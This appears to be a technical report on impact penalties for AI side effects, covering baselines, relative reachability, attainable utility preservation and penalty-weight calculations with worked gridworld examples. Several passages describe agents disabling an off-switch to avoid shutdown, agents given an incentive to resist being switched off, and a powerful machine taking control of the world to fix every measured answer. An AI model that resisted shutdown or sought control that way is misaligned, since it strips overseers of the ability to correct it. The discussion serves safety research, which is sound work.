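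| Further steps of doing nothing | After putting the vase on the belt | After doing nothing instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | whole, on the belt | whole, off the belt |
| 1 | whole, on the belt | whole, off the belt |
| 2 | broken | whole, off the belt |
| 3 and later | broken | whole, off the belt |

Krakovna and colleagues compare the two predictions at every future step, multiply the difference k steps ahead by γᵏ, and scale the sum by 1 − γ. Suppose the deviation is 0 while the vase is whole and d once it has broken. The penalty for putting it on the belt is then

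λ(1 − γ)(γ²d + γ³d + γ⁴d + …) = λγ²d

With γ = 0.99, this is 98% of the penalty for breaking the vase immediately. If the vase took a hundred steps to break, the penalty would be only 37% of the immediate one, so an agent has less reason to avoid damage that is far in the future.

Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single future step instead, nine steps into the episode in their experiments. This is easier to compute but misses anything that happens later. They also give an example in which the agent can detect the damage only with a rollout. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent is running. Comparing "disable the switch now" with "do nothing for one step" gives a difference of only 1, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would disable the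 switch at the next step. If the agent did nothing at that step too, it would shut down. Compared with shutdown, disabling the switch gains 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their γ of 0.996. In their experiments, AUP with rollouts left the switch alone, whereas a version without a model of the world disabled it unless λ was above 1.

Rollouts create their own problem because the agent has to assume it will never act again. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump would predict the take-off but not its planned landing, so the predicted crash would count against a jump it could have landed safely. They recommend predicting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is following.

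### Some things ought to be undone

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave the agent with no reason to prevent damage that it has set in motion. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it plans to close the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing. The agent can then leave the door open and go to the store without any further penalty.

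With the inaction baseline, the agent would still compare its world with one in which it never left the house and the vase is whole, so it would have a reason to close the door. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own action, and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to the inaction baseline, although their earlier experiments had favoured the stepwise version for any penalty meant to cover reversible changes. The door is a worked example rather than an experiment, but the same problem will arise whenever a task requires an action that does harm later unless the agent follows it up. Such tasks are common, and cooking with gas is one example.

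They would change the task reward to stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back. Instead of rewarding the rescue once, the designer could reward the agent at every step that the vase is whole, so the agent would lose reward by returning it to the belt. They think this is reasonable to ask, because it is already the designer's job to describe what the task is meant to achieve.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of getting it. Many tasks provide reward gradually and have no finished state to attach it to. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems to me the most serious, because the fix would create an incentive that impact penalties are partly supposed to remove.

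Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline, and they sketch one for tasks with a clear goal state. The designer would need a diagram of what causes what in the agent's surroundings, and could then forbid the agent to undo the consequences of reaching the goal while letting it undo everything else. The agent would have to leave the rescued vase alone, because the vase's survival is a consequence of taking it off the belt. It could close the open door, because opening it was only a step on the way to the store. Lindner and colleagues do not know how to extend this baseline to tasks without a goal state.

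### When doing nothing is a disaster

Both inaction baselines work badly if doing nothing leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway.

The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable, because at every moment it uses as its comparison what would happen if the agent let go of the wheel. But Lindner and colleagues note that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same fault if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. A better default would be to keep following the road, but that makes sense only for driving, and it is hard to define a safe default that works for every task. An expert could write one for each task, but this takes time and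 isn't always feasible.

The same problem leaves a doomed region with little protection. Suppose a river is going to flood the meadow next to the workshop in seven days and destroy everything in it. An agent that strips the meadow today changes the world, compared with doing nothing, for only those seven days. If a time step is one day and the deviation is d while the meadow would still have been standing, the stepwise penalty with rollouts is

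λ(1 − γ)(d + γd + … + γ⁶d) = λ(1 − γ⁷)d

With γ = 0.99, the penalty for stripping a meadow that will soon flood is about 7% of the penalty for stripping one that would have lasted forever, or 1% if the flood is due at the next step. The agent also has no reason to build a dam, and if the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent would lose reward for saving the meadow.

This follows from what the baseline is for. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explain that it represents what happens by default, which may not be safe, and that bad outcomes the agent did not cause are not its side effects. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar standard, calling an agent's performance detrimental if the result is worse, by the designer's preferences, than if nobody had deployed the agent. Even knocking over a vase can be detrimental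 in this sense, so they judge how serious the damage is against a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Neither reference point would make an agent responsible for the flood.

The starting-state baseline would protect the meadow and could even give the agent a reason to build the dam. But the same incentive made the agent take the customer's sushi. The penalty depends on how far the world has moved from its starting state, regardless of what moved it or whether anyone welcomed the change. To have the agent build the dam but leave the sushi alone, the designer would have to specify which natural changes are bad, and impact penalties were attractive mainly because they avoided that kind of list.

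### An agent that restricts itself

All three baselines can also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would give up reward now to restrict its own choices later. Unless it is playing against someone else, a consistent agent has no reason to do this, because its later choices will be the ones it would make now.

Suppose a robot has to press a blue button, and AUP measures its impact by changes in its ability to pursue one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button. Pressing the red button is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every step it takes to get there. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, so the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one, where the auxiliary goal is worth 0.9³, or 0.73. With the starting-state baseline, the robot loses 0.25λ at that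 point, and smaller amounts just before and after it. The inaction baseline gives the same result, since a robot that had never moved would still be seven steps away.

Suppose the robot can switch on a lock that prevents it from reaching the red button in fewer than seven steps. With the lock on, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.48 throughout the stretch near the red button, and the penalty there disappears. The robot would give up some of its task reward for this lock, even though it was never going to press the red button. Anyone who controlled the lock could demand something from the robot in return for using it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for moving towards or away from the red button rather than for being near it, but the lock removes those penalties too.

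The problem comes from the deviation measure, so changing the baseline does not help. AUP and relative reachability both depend on what the agent could achieve with its available actions, so the agent can change the penalty by changing its own abilities. A measure that counted broken vases would give the robot no reason to use the lock. Treating the lock as part of the state of the world would make the penalty an ordinary function of states and the robot formally consistent, but the robot would still switch on the lock.

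## How can the size of a change be measured?

After choosing a baseline, the designer still needs a way to measure deviation from it. A useful measure gives a large number if the US president is missing but ignores trivial changes. Armstrong and Levinstein remark, for example, that it matters little if the president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. Counting displaced atoms would not work, because anything the agent does or fails to do displaces atoms.

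### Twenty billion questions

"Twenty billion questions" is Armstrong and Levinstein's name for their proposal to compare worlds on a huge number of varied measurements. Two worlds with identical answers count as the same world, wherever their atoms are. The baseline is a world in which nobody switched the machine on. If V stands for one complete set of answers, the penalty is

R = max over V of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

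which is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers.

The machine only estimates how its actions would shift the probabilities, so nobody has to take billions of measurements. The definitions can also be loose. The closing prices in Shanghai could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, as long as it is the same wire in both worlds. The number of questions is what matters, because each one makes it harder for the machine to find a drastic plan that changes none of the answers.

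Someone still has to choose the questions. The machine's own electricity consumption can't be one of them, since it differs as soon as the machine is on, but the consumption of a whole region can be if the machine's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Armstrong and Levinstein also admit that an extremely powerful machine could take control of the world and then set every answer as it chose. They intend the penalty to stop the machine before it takes control.

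The maximum can also miss a complete transformation of the world. Suppose that a million sets of answers are equally likely if the machine stays off, and that switching it on makes a different million equally likely instead. None of the original sets is still possible, but the probability of each set has changed by only one in a million, so R is 0.000001. The formula works better against a machine that steers the world towards one outcome, because the probability of that outcome rises to nearly 1. Adding up the differences would fix this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example.

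Naiff and Goel describe a version that compares the answers themselves instead of their probabilities, so the result depends on how much weight each answer gets. They repeat Armstrong's argument about a machine whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that the measure has to include information about which features people care about, and this brings back part of the list that the designer hoped to avoid. They expect this part to be easier than specifying human values in full, because people can agree that a change is big without agreeing on whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was a big change.

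Armstrong and Levinstein also sketched a measure based on a large set of utility functions. The measure is small if switching the machine on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Relative reachability and AUP are similar, but they measure what the agent could *achieve* from a state, regardless of what the state itself is like.

### Why one broken vase costs as much as a hundred

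Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount factor that the designer can set separately from the one for rewards. If γᵣ is 0.99 and the agent needs three steps, the reachability is 0.97. If the agent can never get there, the reachability is 0. With γᵣ = 1, delays don't count, and reachability is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y.

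*Unreachability* is the simplest measure that uses this definition. For a present state s′ and a baseline b, it is

d(s′; b) = 1 − R(s′; b)

When the robot breaks a vase, no policy can take it back to a state in which the vase is whole, so the deviation is 1, the maximum. If it breaks a hundred vases, the deviation is still 1. With the starting-state baseline, a robot that has broken one egg for an omelette gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. The stepwise inaction baseline helps if the robot breaks the vases one at a time, because it penalizes each breakage separately. But tipping over a shelf with a hundred vases on it is a single action, so it gets the same penalty as dropping one vase.

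### Relative reachability by hand

*Relative reachability* replaces the single question of whether the agent can get back to the baseline with a question about every state. It is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. The maximum with 0 means that losses count and gains do not.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases, in which the robot can break either vase or do nothing. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has four states. With γᵣ = 1, their reachabilities are:

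| From | To both whole | To only vase 1 broken | To only vase 2 broken | To both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is the room with both vases whole and the robot breaks vase 1, it loses access to the two states in which vase 1 is whole. The deviation is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses access to three states, and the deviation is 3/4. When delays count, with γᵣ = 0.99, the deviation for breaking vase 1 is 0.4975 instead of 0.5, because the robot would have needed one step to reach the state with only vase 2 broken, and losing that state therefore counts as 0.99.

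Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states, and each breakage halves the number that the robot can still reach. After k breakages the deviation is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so the first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Smashing a hundred vases produces less than twice the deviation of smashing one. The measure is sensitive to the amount of damage, as Krakovna and colleagues say, but this sensitivity fades quickly when the damage consists of many separate losses.

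One proposal is to give some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. The right weights could make the penalty the same for every broken vase, for example by counting only the states with exactly one whole vase. But the designer would have to know which states to pick.

Requiring an exact match between states is also too strict outside a toy world. A robot that puts a vase back a millimetre from its old place has not restored the old state. For large worlds, Krakovna and colleagues propose a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. If δ is the distance between the two states, the credit is e^(−δ), which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very different state. Defining that distance is left to the designer and raises much the same difficulty as choosing the twenty billion questions. Reachability also reflects only how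 long it takes to restore something, not what else the restoration requires. If the agent could restore something in one step but at ruinous expense, the measured loss would be very small.

### Why not simply count the agent's options?

*Empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given time. Maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would also encourage interference, because the agent would have more options if it took the customer's sushi.

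Penalizing a drop in empowerment below the baseline would miss some side effects. In the room with two vases, the agent can reach two states when only one vase is broken, whichever one it is. If vase 2 would have broken anyway and the agent breaks vase 1 instead, its empowerment is the same as in the baseline. The relative reachability penalty is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only vase 2 is broken. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends on how the designer encodes the agent's actions, which should make no difference to the size of an effect.

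### Attainable utility preservation

AUP measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. For auxiliary function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect under that function if it took action a now and then pursued the function as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with the no-op:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

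scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses.

A robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and two auxiliary functions. The first gives 1 for each step the vase is whole, and the second gives 1 for each step the robot is by the window, which is three steps away. If the robot does nothing for one step, the first function is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The second is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, because the robot would reach the window after waiting one step and walking three.

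If the robot walks through the vase, it collects the first function's reward only for the current step but gets one step closer to the window. If it steps around the vase, the vase stays whole and the robot ends up one step further from the window.

| Action | Value of the vase function | Value of the window function | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6.56 | 0 | 0 |
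| Walk through the vase | 1 | 7.29 | 9.73 | 0.59 |
| Step around the vase | 10 | 5.90 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

The scale is 10 + 6.56 = 16.56. The penalty for walking through the vase is about fifteen times the penalty for stepping around it. Even the harmless step is penalized, because it changes how soon the robot could reach the window.

The designer needs the scaling term because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying all of them by 1,000 would not change the best way to pursue any of them, but without the scaling term it would multiply the penalty by 1,000. The term does not remove every arbitrary choice. Adding 1 to each auxiliary reward at every step also leaves the best policies unchanged, but it raises the scaling term from 16.56 to 36.56 and cuts the scaled penalty for walking through the vase from 0.59 to 0.27. Turner and colleagues allow the designer to divide by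 the penalty for some mild action instead, and they prove that neither kind of change then affects the result.

With one auxiliary function for each vase, AUP would penalize tipping over a shelf of a hundred vases a hundred times as much as dropping one, so it can avoid the fading sensitivity of relative reachability. But to write those functions, the designer would have to think of the vases. Turner and colleagues hope to avoid this by drawing the auxiliary functions at random. They expect an action that affects one ability to affect many others, including the agent's ability to pursue whatever goal the designer should have given it.

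### One family of measures

Krakovna and colleagues call both relative reachability and AUP *value-difference measures*, with the general form

d(s′; b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s′))

Here x ranges over some sources of value, Vₓ is the value of a state according to x, wₓ is the weight on x, and f determines how differences in value count.

| | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of value x | all states | the auxiliary reward functions |
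| Vₓ | how easily the agent can reach x | the most reward the agent could collect under x |
| wₓ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of functions |
| f | losses only | losses and gains |

The designer can choose f separately from the rest.

Relative reachability is a special case of AUP. It results when each state has its own auxiliary reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the agent can collect each reward only once, and f counts only losses. If the agent could collect a reward repeatedly, then with a discount factor of 0.99, a state where it could stay would count for 100 times as much as one it could only pass through. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP further. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during use, rather than fixing it in advance, to keep the rate of violations within a guaranteed limit.

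### The box and the corner

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three measures in the Sokoban-like gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every move, and a box blocks its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. The agent can also take a slightly longer route by pushing the box to the right, where it can still be moved.

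Neither push is fully reversible. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the starting state on either route. Unreachability is 1 either way, so the agent takes the shorter route. The agent scored 0 with all three baselines, no better than an agent with no penalty.

Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1 with every baseline. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, and it also prevents the agent from achieving any auxiliary goal that involves moving the box. Both measures penalize pushing it to the right much less. The experiment confirms that the unreachability measure fails when the task requires an irreversible step, as many tasks do. It does not show how well the other two measures rank larger amounts of damage, since it involved only one box.

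### Should gains count?

Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent for becoming more able to do things, using the case of an agent that expects someone to switch it off. If it hides or disables the switch, it can pursue every auxiliary goal better than it could after shutdown. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize this escape, even though the designer may have wanted to switch the agent off to correct its goal. A measure that also counts gains penalizes the agent both for escaping and for switching itself off when nobody asked it to, since switching itself off reduces what it can do compared with the no-op.

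Krakovna and colleagues tested this in Turner and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, where the agent can reach the goal only if it disables the switch. With the inaction baseline, agents that used relative reachability or AUP disabled the switch if they counted only losses, but left it alone if they also counted gains. Agents that used unreachability left it alone too. With the starting-state baseline, all the agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

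The result depends on how the model represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They also had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline, because their rollout method assumes an environment without randomness.

Counting gains also matters for an agent that gathers resources. Return to the workshop and the meadow, and suppose that the auxiliary goals are keeping the meadow in flower, building things in the workshop and heating the house. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. New batteries would raise the workshop goal to 14 and the heating goal to 13, whether they came from the meadow or from a solar panel on bare rock. Destroying the meadow would lower the first goal to 1. The last two columns leave out the meadow goal, as if the designer had forgotten it. Before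 scaling, the penalties are:

| What the agent does | Losses only | Losses and gains | Losses only, meadow forgotten | Losses and gains, meadow forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips the meadow for batteries | 9 | 16 | 0 | 7 |
| Puts a solar panel on bare rock | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Flattens the meadow for no return | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions give the meadow some protection if the designer remembered it. If the designer forgot it, an agent that counts only losses can strip it without penalty, while an agent that counts gains still loses 7. That penalty is for gaining the batteries, which help with other goals, and not for destroying the flowers. Resources useful enough to tempt an indifferent agent into the meadow will usually improve its results on some auxiliary goals too. Counting gains therefore counteracts the incentive to strip the meadow for resources, but it does not stop the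 agent from flattening a forgotten meadow by accident.

The second row shows the drawback. The solar panel harms nobody, but the agent loses 7 for building it. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can hinder desirable changes. Repairing a lift, charging the spare batteries and finding a cheaper way to make a medicine all increase what the agent can do, and that increase may be the whole purpose of the task. A designer can lower λ to get such tasks done, but this also lowers the penalty for stripping the meadow.

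Researchers have not settled on one answer. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) keeps the stepwise comparison with the no-op but aims to penalize only actions with negative effects. This suits an agent that is meant to be helpful. For an agent that might take over a region or resist shutdown, gains are a more important part of the measure than losses.

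### Saving the world for the next task

Relative reachability and AUP began as intuitive measures that worked well in gridworlds. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a measure from a reason to care about side effects, namely that the designer may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

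The agent therefore receives an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and the agent treats all states as equally likely to be the next goal. If the agent would need Nᵢ steps to complete task i, the extra reward is

λ · D · average over tasks of γ^Nᵢ

where D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every earlier step. The factor 1 − γ comes from treating the discount factor as the chance that the current task continues for another step. Breaking the vase removes the reward for every future task that needs it, so the designer does not have to write a separate penalty.

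Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a stronger justification for a similar idea. They describe an agent that does not know its true objective but will learn it at a later time step. Its best policy trades off its current reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. Penalizing side effects is then part of acting sensibly under uncertainty, although the argument assumes that someone will eventually tell the agent its true objective.

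The extra reward alone made the agent take the customer's sushi, since a future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with an imaginary *reference agent*, which starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing so far. For each future task, both agents head for the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The real agent gets the reward only when both have arrived, so Nᵢ in the formula becomes the number of steps the slower agent takes. In the reference agent's world, the customer has eaten the sushi, so the reference agent never completes a task that requires it, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

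In a world without chance events, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline when only losses count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs three steps to complete some task. If the real agent needs five, its reward for that task is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, while doing nothing would have earned it 0.9³ = 0.73. Relative reachability would subtract the difference, 0.14. If the real agent needs only one step, it has to wait for the reference agent and gets 0.73, with no bonus or penalty for being faster. Because gains do not count, the method should share the weakness of the loss-only agents that disabled the off-switch, though the 2020 experiments did not include an off-switch.

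They did include a room with a vase on the shortest route, the box gridworld, and a variant of Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can get to them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't recover them. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task can't be done without irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task method with a reward for *reversibility*, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting state. They set λ as high as they could while the agent still completed its task. The average number of side effects per episode was:

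| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins | Three boxes and three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, computed exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward protected the vase but failed wherever the task required an irreversible step. Once the agent has taken a coin, it can't return to the starting state, so the reward no longer discourages it from ruining the boxes. The exact future-task method avoided every side effect in the worlds small enough to compute. The neural network could handle the largest world, but it ruined about a quarter of the boxes when there were two and about a third when there were three. A larger network of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because Krakovna and colleagues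 chose hidden layers of 30 units after trying sizes up to 200.

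## How heavy must the penalty be to protect the region?

An agent penalized for changing a region is no longer indifferent to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from Theorem 3 that most agents will go after useful resources unless their utility function strongly discourages it. An impact penalty can discourage it, and the theorem then gives a lower limit on λ.

### From a penalty to a utility function

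Suppose the designer charges the penalty once, when the agent stops, and the penalty depends only on the final state of region h. The agent's total is then

U(s) − λ · d(sₕ; bₕ)

where sₕ is the final state of the region and bₕ is its baseline. The agent's original utility was the same for every state of h, so the penalty is now its only reason to prefer one state of h to another. The best state is the baseline, which costs nothing. The worst is the state with the largest possible deviation, D, which costs λD. Theorem 3 compares the value of a region's resources with Δu, the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, and here

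Δu = λD

If h's resources improve the result elsewhere by more than λD, every optimal plan takes some of them.

The theorem does not guarantee that a larger λ will protect the region, because the agent may be able to take the resources while causing much less than the maximum deviation. To find a weight that does, the designer has to divide each plan's gain by the deviation it causes. The region is safe once λ is above the largest of these ratios.

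### Four bits and eighty-one configurations

The Bit Universe is small enough to work this out in full. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

Region h has four intact bits, which the agent does not value. Four bits outside h are set to 0, and the agent scores one point for each one it fixes by turning it into a 1. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves h alone, it can burn two of the outside bits and use the energy to fix the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns everything in h, it can fix all four outside bits and score 4. If it burns only one bit in h, it must also burn an outside bit to fix two others, so it still scores 2.

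The deviation measure is relative reachability without delays, applied to h alone. Each bit in h can be 0, 1 or X, so the region has 3⁴ = 81 configurations. We assume for simplicity that the agent can always find the energy to flip an unburned bit. It can then reach all 81 configurations from the intact region, and each burned bit divides that number by three. After burning all four bits, it can reach only one configuration, so the deviation is 80/81.

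| Bits burned in h | Best score outside | Deviation | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 8/9 | 2.11 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3 | 26/27 | 2.04 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4 | 80/81 | 3.01 | 2.02 | 1.53 |

Burning all of h gains the agent 2 points and causes a deviation of 80/81, so the agent burns all of it when λ is below 2 ÷ (80/81) = 2.025 and none of it when λ is above that. Theorem 3 gives the same figure because the plan that gains the most points also does the most damage.

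No weight makes the agent stop halfway. Once it has burned two bits, burning the other two gains it a point outside the region and adds only 8/81 to the deviation. It would refrain from that last step only if λ were above 10.125, and at that weight it would not have burned the first two.

### Larger regions and damaged regions

A penalty weight that protects four bits may not protect ten. With m bits in h and m zeros outside, stripping h gains about m/2 points. Relative reachability is an average, so the deviation never exceeds 1, however many bits are destroyed. The weight needed is therefore about m/2, which is 5 for ten bits and 500 for a thousand. In this respect relative reachability hardly improves on unreachability, which gives a deviation of 1 if any bit is burned. In the four-bit case, unreachability would have given a threshold of 2 instead of 2.025.

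The same measure also gives less protection to a region that is already damaged. Suppose one of the four bits in h would be burned even if the agent did nothing. The baseline region can then reach only 27 of the 81 configurations, so the agent has less reachability to destroy. Burning two of the three remaining bits causes a deviation of 24/81, or 8/27, and raises the outside score from 2 to 3. The agent will burn them unless λ is at least 27/8 = 3.375. At λ = 2.5, it therefore burns two bits in this damaged region, although it would spare an intact one.

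This case also shows that the agent can take bits at penalties Theorem 3 does not cover. Burning all three remaining bits would cause the maximum deviation, 26/81, so the theorem guarantees that the agent takes something only if λ is below 3.115. Between 3.115 and 3.375, the agent still takes two bits.

Damage to the region had made the loss of two bits count a third as much, so the weight needed to prevent that loss tripled. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment from outside the literature on side effects, in which an agent explores a world with holes and receives a weighted penalty for unsafe states. When the experimenters reduced the cost of a hole, they needed a larger weight to get similar behaviour. They concluded that in practice the weight should be chosen according to the scale of the costs. That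 is manageable if all holes have the same cost, but under relative reachability the cost of a given loss depends on how much else is already lost.

A penalty of 1 for each bit burned in h, with no averaging, avoids both problems. Each extra point outside then requires burning two bits in h, so the threshold is 1/2 however many bits h has, even after one is lost. If the number of zeros outside is odd, burning a single bit in h is enough to gain a point, and the threshold is 1. But the designer can penalize each bit only if the region is already divided into units that matter equally. In a meadow, someone would have to decide whether the unit is a flower, a square metre or a species.

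### Charging for the whole world

The agent in these examples is penalized only for damage to h, so the designer already knew which region needed protection. Impact penalties are supposed to work without that knowledge. Suppose instead that relative reachability covers all eight bits, which have 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. Burning a bit outside h then incurs the same penalty as burning one inside it.

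| What the agent does | Score | Deviation | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns all of h and fixes four zeros | 4 | 80/81 | 2.02 | 0.05 | −0.94 |
| Burns two zeros and fixes the other two | 2 | 8/9 | 0.22 | −1.56 | −2.44 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent strips h when λ is below 4.05 and does nothing when λ is above it. No value of λ makes the agent do the modest job outside and leave h alone, as the designer wants, because that job earns half as much as stripping h and, by this measure, does nearly as much damage. If the penalty is applied per bit instead, the agent still strips h when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1.

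The outcome is better if the agent has a harmless source of energy. If it starts with two units, it can fix two zeros without burning anything, and it does so whenever λ is above 2.25. The vase in the living room was similar, since the robot could take a detour that broke nothing. A penalty on the whole world can steer an agent towards a less damaging way of doing its task, but if every way of doing the task destroys something, the penalty does not specially protect the region the designer would most want to keep.

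### When the agent pays at every step

Theorem 3 covers utility functions that depend only on the final state. Krakovna and colleagues subtract their penalty at every time step, so the total also depends on when the agent does the damage and on what it did before.

Take the example with four bits again, with a charge for h alone and no discounting. Under the inaction baseline, the agent keeps paying for a stripped region until it stops. If it strips h and then runs for another hundred steps, it pays about 99λ for those steps, and a λ of 0.03 would be enough to deter it. But an agent that can choose its moment will wait until the end. It can burn only one bit in h per step, and it needs one more step to spend the last unit of energy, so it has to pay for at least five steps:

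λ(2/3 + 8/9 + 26/27 + 80/81 + 80/81) = 4.49λ

The threshold falls from 2.025 to about 0.45. A designer who worked out λ for an agent that strips the region early would have set it far too low.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalties for the four burns are 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and 2/81 of λ. These add up to 80/81 of λ, so the threshold is still 2.025 for an agent that plans all four burns from the start. However, each burned bit becomes part of the next baseline, and the fourth penalty is only 1/27 of the first. If the agent burns one bit by mistake, the rest of the region is in the same position as the damaged region, and λ = 2.5 no longer protects it.

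AUP departs further from the theorem because it also penalizes gains, such as a new stock of energy. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent's resources are not part of any region's state, so no utility function over regions can represent that penalty.

The comparison behind the proof still works for all these penalties. If taking resources from the region gains the agent more than it adds to the penalties, leaving the region alone is not the best plan. But the designer loses the simple formula, because they can no longer calculate the added penalties directly from the region's worst state.

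### How researchers have set the weight

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights in their gridworlds: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. For each penalty in each world, they kept the weight with the highest average score over the last 100 episodes of training. They computed the score with the hidden performance function, which represents what the designer really wants.

This is a fair way to compare penalties, because if one fails at all eight weights, poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason. But a designer could not use this method, since anyone who could write down the hidden function could give it to the agent as its reward and would not need a penalty. The good scores in those experiments therefore show that a suitable λ exists in each world, but not that anyone could find it without knowing the side effect in advance.

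In the AUP gridworlds, Turner and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.67 by default and also tested other values. The agent received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With small weights, it began to cause side effects in the world where it can push a box into a corner. With any weight above 1, it never reached the goal.

The limit of 1 follows from the way AUP scales its penalty. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue its auxiliary goals and their values all drop to zero. The penalty then equals the term it is divided by, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The agent receives 1 − λ for finishing, which is negative if λ is above 1. The gridworld with the vase on the conveyor belt is an exception because it has no goal square.

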